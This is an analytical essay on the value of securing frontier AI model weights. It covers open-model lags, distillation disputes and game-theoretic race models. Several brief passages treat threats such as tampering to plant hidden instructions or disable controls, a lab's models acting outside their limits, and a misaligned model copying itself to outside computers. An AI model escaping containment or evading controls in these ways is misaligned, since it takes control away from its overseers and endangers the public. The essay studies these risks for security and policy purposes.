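Premise 4, that prevention does good on every view, holds for some routes to harm much more clearly than for others.

| Route to harm | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | If one distrusts the leading lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief misuses the model | Benefit survives: the model will obey whoever steals it | Benefit survives: fewer careless people run a model that they may not be able to control | Survives against terrorists and criminals; weaker if the thief is no worse than the lab |
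| A rival state gains the capability | Survives if the leader would use its power better than the rival would | Survives if the leader spends its lead on safety | Doubtful, and may reverse: the rival might have kept the lab in check |
| Someone tampers with the model | Survives: an attacker could turn an obedient model against its users | Survives: an attacker could disable the controls on a dangerous model | Survives against outsiders and lone employees, but not against the lab's own leaders |
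| The lab's models act outside their limits | Smaller, though mistakes in training or testing could still cause harm | Largest | Survives if the lab really applies the controls, which outsiders may be unable to check |

The value of protection against tampering and escape depends least on who deserves to be ahead. Even people who want the leading lab to lose its advantage have little reason to want hidden instructions in its models or its agents escaping onto other companies' networks. The benefit of keeping a capability from a rival state, which matters most to Aschenbrenner, depends much more on how the leader would use its lead.

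People who distrust the lab may also care less about leaks in general. Casper argues in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that openly available models spread power and enable a great deal of safety research, although he acknowledges their risks. But theft usually brings few of these benefits. A spy agency that steals a model will probably keep it private, so only one more organisation gains power and outside researchers learn nothing. Someone who values openness can therefore support protection against theft while also asking the lab to publish more.

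METR wants labs to secure their weights before they build more powerful models, but also to disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers, because the public should not have to accept risks it doesn't know about. It admits that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. This conflict matters to anyone who distrusts the lab, since a company with strong security could still misuse its own models in secret.

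### Agreement on benefits is not enough

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because premise 4 covers only the harm that security prevents. The value of a measure m on view w is V(m | w) = B(w) − C(w), where B(w) is the expected harm it prevents, minus the money and research time it uses, and C(w) is the expected harm from its side effects. The premises support the claim that B(w) is positive on every view. But a measure is robustly beneficial only if B(w) is greater than C(w) on every view, and agreement about B(w) alone cannot establish that.

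In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan doubts the consensus for this sort of reason. He asks readers to imagine a world in which anyone can easily steal any model. Thieves would do a great deal of damage, but companies would also have less reason to spend billions of dollars on models that competitors could immediately copy, so AI might advance more slowly. Better security would then protect the public from thieves but also make dangerous models more profitable to build. Advocates therefore need a fifth premise, that side effects like this do not outweigh the harm that security prevents on any of the main views.

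## How much harm does weight theft add when rivals can copy or catch up anyway?

Weighing the side effects of security against its benefits requires some idea of how large the benefits are. The benefits of preventing theft are smaller than they first appear, because other developers will probably match today's best model within months, and some will publish their models for anyone to download. Preventing a theft therefore usually delays the thief's access to the capability rather than denying it permanently. The counterfactual harm of the theft, meaning the harm beyond what would have happened without it, depends on how long that delay would have lasted and what the thief would have done in the meantime.

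### A formula for the benefit

A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

harm prevented = (fall in theft probability) × (share of the capability the thief has the chips to use) × (harm per month) × (months until the thief would have matched it anyway)

In symbols, H = Δp × s × h × m.

- Δp is how much a security measure lowers the chance that a particular thief gets the model. If the chance falls from 30% to 10%, Δp is 0.2. The same measure might achieve that against a criminal gang and almost nothing against a leading intelligence service.
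- s is a number between 0 and 1. Weights are useless without chips to run them, and some uses need far more chips than others. One copy of a model can help a gang write malicious software, whereas a government that wants thousands of copies doing research needs a data centre.
- h is the harm the thief would do each month if he had enough chips to use the whole capability. It is the hardest term to estimate, and the one where people's views about alignment and rival states matter most.
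- m is the time between the theft and the day the thief would have had an equally good model without stealing it, whether by doing his own research, distilling the lab's model or downloading an open one.

Because the terms multiply, the benefit is close to zero if any one term is. Preventing a theft achieves little if the thieves have no chips, or if they would have had an equivalent model a week later anyway.

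The formula covers only the theft of weights, so it omits the benefits of preventing tampering and containing a lab's own models, as well as the money and research time that security takes and its side effects. It assumes that harm stops when the thief would have caught up anyway, which is wrong for anything irreversible, such as an epidemic started in the second month. It counts every month equally, although a new hacking ability probably does the most damage early on, before defenders have adapted. With several possible thieves, the total is the sum of H for each, adjusted for the chance that someone steals the model again from a thief who guards it badly. The value of h may also be small or even negative for someone who thinks a rival would keep the leading lab in check.

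### How long would it take to catch up?

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence about m, because anyone who might steal a closed model can download an open one instead. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the two using an index that combines many tests into one score. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

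The lag on hacking tasks seems to be similar or somewhat longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. For most of 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

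Later and broader tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the newer GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six or seven months earlier on cyber tasks. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five fields, whereas AISI had put it five months behind on its short hacking tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index had the same bias, the four-month lag it shows would really be closer to eight months.

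All these figures describe the usual delay between public models, which may differ from m for a particular theft. A lag is known only once somebody catches up. AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, and it warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example of the difference. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. Someone who stole the best closed model would have gained nine points over GLM-5.2, and the 3.4-month figure does not show how long closing that gap would take.

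Release dates also leave out the time that a lab keeps a model to itself. Let L be the months between the lab's public release and a rival's, r the months from finishing the model to releasing it, and t the months from finishing it to the theft. The thief then gains m = r + L − t months. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August, r is 3 and L is 4. Stealing the model in January gains the thief seven months, while stealing it in June gains two. A lab's newest unreleased model is therefore usually worth more to a thief than one it already sells, even apart from any difference in capability.

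For some thieves, m is shorter than the open-model lag, because a rival company may have a better model than the one it publishes. The measured lag also reflects any copying and any undetected theft, so it does not measure how fast rivals would advance without copying or theft.

### What distillation copies and what it misses

Rivals who distill a model learn only from its answers to the questions they ask, so they may miss abilities they never thought to ask about. They also need the chips and engineers to train their own model, and have to collect new answers when the lab releases a better one. The weights contain everything the model can do, and a thief can use them without a training run.

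A distiller is also limited to what the lab offers its customers. He can't question unreleased models, and he can't always see the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which is especially useful for training. Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning to make it harder to copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Such protection can fail. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at Xint used a flaw in an OpenAI system to move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

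Most distillation is legitimate. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the major AI companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that use false accounts to copy a competitor's model against its terms of service.

The most specific counts come from Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. If the operators spread the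 work evenly, each account made only about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer might make as many, which helps explain why a lab can't simply block heavy users. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a February memo to a committee of the House of Representatives, according to Mahmood's later testimony to the same committee.

The US government has taken up the labs' complaint. In April, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI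 models*, the agencies consider distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy and accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models. They also argue that distillation lets Chinese companies keep closing the gap without paying for the research, computing power and electricity that a frontier model requires (Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reprints their announcement). They add that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training leaves out the cost of the data it acquired by distillation.

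The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

China rejected the accusation the next day. Its Commerce Ministry called the claims baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. In the full statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models. This has some support, since Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking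 Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The Commerce Ministry defended distillation without clearly denying that the six companies had trained on American models' answers, so whether some copying happened is less in doubt than how much it mattered. The labs' counts of exchanges don't measure how much capability passed from one model to another, and those labs have a commercial interest in the result. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting AI models because of it.

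Whatever the answer, distillation affects the value of guarding weights. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of answers from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, and several of the lags above are measured from Z.ai's models. If distillation helped Z.ai stay only a few months behind, effective defences against it would lengthen the lag and make theft more attractive. If the lag grew from four months to eight, stolen weights would be worth twice as much under the formula. A lab that blocks distillation but guards its weights poorly may therefore push some rivals from distillation to theft.

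Distillation will be difficult to block in any case. Distillers can buy records of legitimate users' conversations with a model, so the lab has no suspicious account to close. The agencies suggest that labs secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing it.

### What a thief can do with the weights

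Banerjee thinks several of the possible reasons for stealing a frontier model's weights are weak. Selling public access to a stolen model would probably not be profitable, because a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was unreleased, the lab could release it and undercut the thief. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts even this, since a buyer could wait a couple of months for an open model almost as good.

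Weights usually reveal little about training methods, but Banerjee allows for an exception if a lab has trained a model on its own internal documents, because a thief could then question the model about them. One of his readers replied that current models probably weren't trained on such documents. Stealing the methods directly is a separate problem, though Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal the weights would already have stolen many of the methods.

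A more serious motive for theft is removing the model's safeguards. A government could use the altered model for mass surveillance, and a terrorist could use it to help make a biological weapon. If an open model can already do the same job, stealing a closed one adds almost no harm.

Banerjee also considers activists who would publish a stolen model because they believe in openness. This could do more harm than a private theft, since every other possible thief would get the model at once. He thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because being caught would hurt it diplomatically and the lab could easily recognise its own model. For instance, the lab could train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, and try the phrase on the suspected copy. His remaining case is a misaligned model that copies itself to computers outside the lab's control. The "thief" would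 then not be a rival who was going to catch up anyway, and m has no obvious meaning.

The most valuable target on Banerjee's list is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. He imagines a future model that makes a lab's research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal the model and speed up its own research by the same factor.

Some arithmetic shows why this could do the lab so much harm. Suppose the lab is ahead of a rival by 12 months of work at ordinary speed when it starts using the new model, which makes its work five times as fast. Over the next three months the lab does 15 months' worth of work while the rival does three, so the lead grows to 24 months' worth. If the rival instead steals the model on the first day and can use it just as well, both do 15 months' worth of work and the lead stays at 12. The rival could then reach the lab's current position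 in 2.4 months (12 ÷ 5), rather than the 24 months it would need at ordinary speed without the theft.

The real effect would probably be smaller, because much AI research consists of experiments that need chips, and a rival with fewer chips would not become five times faster just by having the same model. But even a twofold speedup would still benefit the rival after the date when it would have matched the stolen model on its own, because it would have spent the intervening months building better ones. The formula leaves this out, so it probably understates the harm of stealing such a model.

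Banerjee thinks a lab would greatly tighten its security after a theft, so an attacker might get only one chance, though he would not be surprised if it got many. A state that expected only one chance would have reason to wait for a model like this. The absence of known thefts so far would then be poor evidence that its spies can't carry one out.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a rival state tries to steal one of two models. The first is a released model that the state would otherwise have matched in four months, and the second is an unreleased research model with a year's lead. In either case, better security would lower the state's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The numbers below are illustrative, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

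| | Released model | Unreleased research model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in theft probability (Δp) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share the thief has the chips to use (s) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Harm per month at full use (h) | 10 | 50 |
| Months until matched anyway (m) | 4 | 12 |
| Harm prevented (H) | 4 | 30 |

Security prevents 7.5 times as much harm for the unreleased model. The longer lead triples the harm prevented and the greater harm per month multiplies it by five, but the shortage of chips halves it by limiting the thief to a smaller share of the model's use. If security cost the equivalent of 10 units in either case, it would be worth buying for the unreleased model but not for the released one. A measure that worked as well but cost 2 units would be worth buying for both.

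The result is sensitive to the thief's chips. If he could use only 5% of the research model's capability, H would fall from 30 to 6, and the expensive measure would no longer be worthwhile. The result is equally sensitive to the lead, and the assumed lead of a year is longer than any of the public lags reported above. If open models lag by seven months, a lab would need to keep its model internal for another five months to have a year's lead, or make a jump that rivals found unusually hard to repeat. Someone who expects neither should use a smaller m.

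### Do open models make weight security pointless?

Guarding the best model may look like a waste of money if one nearly as good is always free to download. Open models are already useful to attackers. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model developed them from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

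The objection is largely right about an older released model that an open model has already matched. In that case m is zero, and protecting the weights from a thief who could download the open model has no benefit. The EU's Code of Practice follows the same logic in exempting models that a downloadable model has already surpassed.

The argument that theft adds little harm because rivals can copy or catch up anyway is much weaker for unreleased models. Open models are months behind the models labs have released and further behind the ones they haven't. The model that would most help a rival's research is likely to be one that no outsider can download or distil. An open model with half the ability may also be much less than half as useful, if only the better model can carry out a whole research project or attack.

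A rival's shortage of chips can make theft either more or less harmful. A rival with few chips can't make much use of a stolen model, which lowers s. But a rival may have enough chips to run a frontier model and too few of the right ones to train it. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek greatly delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had to go back to Nvidia chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. DeepSeek does use Huawei's chips to run the finished model. Stealing weights would let a company in that position skip training, the step that export controls make hardest, while distilling a model or catching up independently would not. The company would still have to adapt the stolen model to its own chips.

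Criminals and terrorists usually cannot train a frontier model at all, so for them m is roughly the time until someone publishes an equivalent. AISI describes this gap of four to seven months as time in which defenders who have the closed model can prepare. They can find flaws in widely used software and fix them before attackers have the same ability. A gang that stole the model in its first week would remove most of that head start. The Firefox result suggests that even a delay of days can matter, since the attacks worked only on users who hadn't yet received the fix.

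A gang would probably need to rent chips to run a stolen frontier model, because the file is too large for an ordinary computer, and the rental company might notice. Price would be less of an obstacle. AISI estimates that the same long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If the gang used its own consumer hardware, it might have to wait longer for an open model, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for such hardware took up to a year to match the frontier.

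The objection also assumes that companies will keep publishing models close to the frontier, but they could stop. Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, according to Epoch AI. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot did the same with their best models, m would rise sharply for all thieves who can't train their own models. A lab that had neglected its security because open models were close behind could then need a year or more to improve it.

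## Does security buy time for caution or make racing more attractive?

Stronger security helps the leading lab keep its lead longer. Whether that makes AI development safer depends on how the lab and its rivals respond. The lab could use the extra time to test its models and build safeguards. But winning is worth more if the winner can keep the prize to itself, so the lab and its rivals might race harder.

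### The caution argument and the prize argument

A lab that expects a rival to steal its best model has little reason to slow down, since the rival could overtake it during the pause. Preventing theft would let the lab spend part of its lead on safety and still finish first.

Suppose a lab needs six months at full speed to build its next model. A rival with half as many chips would need 12, and must first spend 12 months matching the lab's current model. The rival will therefore have the next model in 24 months, so the lab can delay for up to 18 months without losing first place. If the rival steals the current model's weights today, the lab can delay for only six. The lab would still have those six months because stealing the weights does not reduce its advantage in chips.

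Jordan doubts the consensus on security because he thinks better security makes racing more attractive. In *Hot Take*, he contrasts a world where theft is easy with one where nobody can steal a trained model. In the second world, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a huge incentive to race. The real world is somewhere in between, and Jordan thinks each improvement in security strengthens that incentive, because fewer thieves can take a share of the winner's profits and power.

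This prize argument can be put as a formula. Let W be the value of winning the race, L the value of losing it, and q the probability that the loser steals the winner's system. Assume that theft makes the two sides equal, so that each then gets E. The winner expects (1 − q)W + qE, and the loser expects (1 − q)L + qE. The stake, meaning how much better it is to win than to lose, is the difference between them:

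stake = (1 − q)(W − L)

If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 20, the stake is 16 with weak security (q = 0.8) and 64 with strong security (q = 0.2). Suppose cutting corners on safety would raise a competitor's chance of winning by 10 percentage points but add 4 in expected losses from accidents. With weak security, the higher chance of winning is worth 1.6, which is less than the expected losses, so the competitor stays careful. With strong security, it is worth 6.4, so the competitor cuts corners.

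Better security at one lab also raises the stake for its rival, because losing to a secure lab is worse than losing to one that leaks. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and theft leaves both sides with 60. If only one lab cuts its probability of theft, q, from 0.8 to 0.2, the stake rises from 16 to 40 for both.

The formula applies only to theft by a competitor in the race. A criminal gang that steals a model doesn't help the losing lab catch up with the winner, so keeping gangs out barely changes the stake. The prize argument may therefore count against SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop states, but it hardly counts against SL3.

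Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use similar reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* to argue that states should not race. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any state could get that far ahead if competitors can steal its model and have the skill to use and improve it.

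Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the incentives with payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters. If two states both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, the state that holds back gets 0. If racing's advocates are right, the lone racer gets 4, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead give the lone racer 3, so a state gains nothing by racing if the other holds back.

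If better security pushed that number back towards 4, racing would become more tempting again. This inference is limited, though, because theft is only one of the reasons given for lowering the number. A losing state could also distil the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and the leader might lose control of its own AI.

### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

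A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model has n teams, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A higher μ makes capability matter more and cutting corners matter less. The solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

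| What each team knows | Safety in equilibrium (never more than 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the leading team, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second |

The formula Δ/e comes from the second team's choice. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The second team would then win, but its AI would be safe with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. A leader that chose a higher s would lose the race.

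Adding theft to this race illustrates the argument that security buys time for caution. If e is 0.8 and the lead is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. Now suppose the second team steals a model that closes two-thirds of the gap, leaving a lead of 0.2. The leader's safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the theft closed the whole gap, the leader would take no precautions.

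The prize argument fits into the same formula, because it concerns e. Suppose the loser has a probability q of stealing the finished AI, and a loser who steals it does as well as the winner. The cost of losing then falls from e to (1 − q)e. Security therefore raises Δ by preventing theft during the race, which makes the leader safer, and raises e by preventing theft afterwards, which makes it less safe. With q at 0.5, the leader chooses these levels of safety:

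| | The loser can't steal the finished AI | The loser has a 50% chance of stealing it |
|---|---|---|
| No theft during the race (lead of 0.6) | 75% | 100% |
| Theft during the race (lead of 0.2) | 25% | 50% |

A lab that is secure throughout chooses 75% safety, while one that is insecure throughout chooses 50%, so security increases safety in this case. If q, the risk of theft after the race, were 0.8, the insecure lab would choose complete safety, and security would reduce safety. The two labs choose the same level when q is two-thirds, because theft during the race cuts the lead to a third of its size and the risk of later theft cuts the stake to a third as well, so the two effects cancel.

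These figures assume that the winner is no worse off after sharing the finished AI. If both sides instead ended up halfway between winning and losing, the winner would have less to lose from a disaster and would be less careful. With q at 0.8, the insecure lab would choose 85% safety rather than 100%.

The least safe case in the table is a lab that becomes secure only after a rival has stolen its model. The rival is then close behind, and whoever wins can keep the prize. This could easily happen. A lab with weak security might build a powerful model for commercial reasons and have it stolen by a foreign state, and the lab's own government, alarmed, might then help it secure everything it builds next. If labs will eventually have strong security anyway, the caution argument is a good reason to have it before the first important theft, and the prize argument provides little reason to wait.

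Security may also change how many teams compete. When no team knows anyone's capability, doubling the number of teams halves the safety each chooses. With μ at 1 and e at 0.8, safety falls from 62.5% with two teams to about 31% with four. Preventing theft keeps some weaker teams from becoming serious competitors, but a prize that nobody can steal may attract investors who would otherwise stay out. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

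### Close races and hidden rivals

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is worth a great deal of risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state that is ahead by d after subtracting its safety effort wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive the race is. When m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. As m grows, the leading state's probability of winning approaches 1.

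Suppose two states are evenly matched and one cuts its safety by 0.2. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. If m is 10, which makes the race more decisive, it rises to about 88%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. They expect a race to be more decisive when the remaining steps are clear, as they tend to be near the end, and less decisive while researchers are still searching for an approach that works.

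The paper leaves spying for future work, but its results suggest that theft would matter most late in the race. A theft that brings two competitors level early on need not make them reckless, because neither gains much by cutting corners at that stage. The same theft near the end could be disastrous, which is another reason to prioritize protecting the late, unreleased models that speed up AI research.

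Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied what happens when rivals know each other's capabilities. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that with maximum enmity, making every team's capability public is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous only in highly decisive races. In the case they simulated, it was safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

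Their historical example of dangerous ignorance is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built up its own arsenal quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, against 40 of its own, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

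Lab security could lead to a similar mistake. A state that steals a rival's model learns exactly how good it is, and if security prevents the theft, that state may assume the worst and race harder. However, a lab can protect its weights and still publish what its models can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results support doing both for most of a race. Near the end of a very decisive race, they support more secrecy about capabilities, although this would make it harder for outsiders to judge the danger.

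Theft can also increase the number of places where a disaster could start. In the basic version of the race, only the winner can cause one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. The more weight the loser had, the more dangerous the race became, partly because each side benefited less from its own precautions. A losing lab that steals a frontier model, then runs and retrains it, would affect overall safety much more than one still working on a weaker model. This supports the caution argument even if the theft doesn't change who wins.

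All of this depends on simplified games. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too much on any one game, including their own. They note that leading AI labs regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula would imply.

### When rivals would rather slow down together

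In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon expressed support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

In their game, each company continually chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, an all-out race. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere in between. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. What the companies do depends on a summary measure of the risk of racing, λ:

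- **Low risk,** λ below (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is an equilibrium, and the companies cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research.
- **Intermediate risk.** Both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each company's choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- **High risk,** λ above (1 − g)α. Pacing is an equilibrium, and all-out racing by both is not.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, λ is 0.9 and both companies would prefer to pace. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader earns slightly more by racing too (0.3448 per unit of initial profit) than by slowing until the rival catches up (0.3396). So slowing down makes sense for the leader only if the rival will respond by slowing down as well.

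In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a bigger lead always makes the leader more careful, because it can take more care and still win. Here, by contrast, the lead brings in extra profit every day, which the leader gives up if it waits for its rival, and waiting becomes less attractive the further behind the rival is. If security protects a large lead, the leader may therefore choose to keep the extra profit rather than use the time for caution.

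Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new models internal for a while before releasing them. During this lag, a company that has agreed to pace can race in secret. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the company that cheats gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, companies can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR.

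In this situation, the threat of theft would discourage cheating, because the rival could discover the secret progress and copy it. Making a lab impossible to rob therefore makes cheating more profitable, unless the lab also lets an outsider verify its progress. In principle, a lab can protect its weights while revealing its progress, and this result gives both companies a selfish reason to want that combination.

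How much the prize matters depends on why labs race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three influences: impatience for future benefits, each lab's failure to count the risk it imposes on others, and the contest between labs. Security mainly changes the contest. An impatient lab that ignores the danger to everyone else would race even for a prize it expected to share.

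### What labs and players have done

Jordan noticed a problem with his own argument. He believes that states could almost certainly steal models from the leading labs. If so, nobody should pay much to develop AGI, because several governments would steal it immediately. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion in one funding round explicitly to build AGI, and he could not explain why investors were willing to pay.

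A likely explanation is that investors and governments want different prizes. Investors want revenue from customers, and a spy agency that steals a model probably won't start a rival business with it. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of stealing a lab's model, but the lab has only a 5% chance of losing its customers as a result. For an investor, q is 0.05 rather than 0.9, and perfect security would raise the stake by only about 5%. Investors may also expect security to improve before AGI arrives, or they may not have thought about theft.

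For a government that wants AGI for military advantage, q really could be 0.9, so better security could increase its stake much more. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a race to AGI had not yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries. We would expect this under weak security if the prize argument is right, but governments may equally have doubted that AGI was close.

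Behavioural evidence suggests that the losing side's reaction matters too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. They also responded to their opponent's last move. By keeping a rival behind, security might therefore make the leader more careful but the rival more reckless. This is most worrying when the rival is close enough to hope to catch up, and least worrying when it is too far behind to build anything dangerous. However, an idealised game is only weak evidence about how companies and governments would behave.

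Simulation games give players more realistic roles. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the US and Chinese governments and some of the two countries' technology companies as they compete to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all the games, but companies usually raced anyway. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Racing almost always developed even when the companies' research was public, which is the opposite of what the prize argument predicts.

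Theft late in the game was especially disruptive. Often one alliance led in hacking while the other led in AI research, and the better hackers could steal the research even when the defenders pooled their resources. Several teams then reached transformative AI at about the same time. If any team failed its safety check, a dice roll, the story ended badly. In other games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.

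These games support the caution argument more than the prize argument, but not strongly. The designers built the game around a race and gave the players hacking powers, so racing and hacking were both likely to appear. No comparison group played with secure labs, and players could not respond to weak security by investing in something else, which is the response Jordan has in mind. The findings also rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who had written records of only 17 of the 43 games.

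Labs' own decisions in 2026 provide more direct evidence of how they use a lead. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the caution argument well, since Anthropic would no longer be prepared to pause if a theft wiped out its lead. But even with a lead, the company could still decide to keep going under such a policy.

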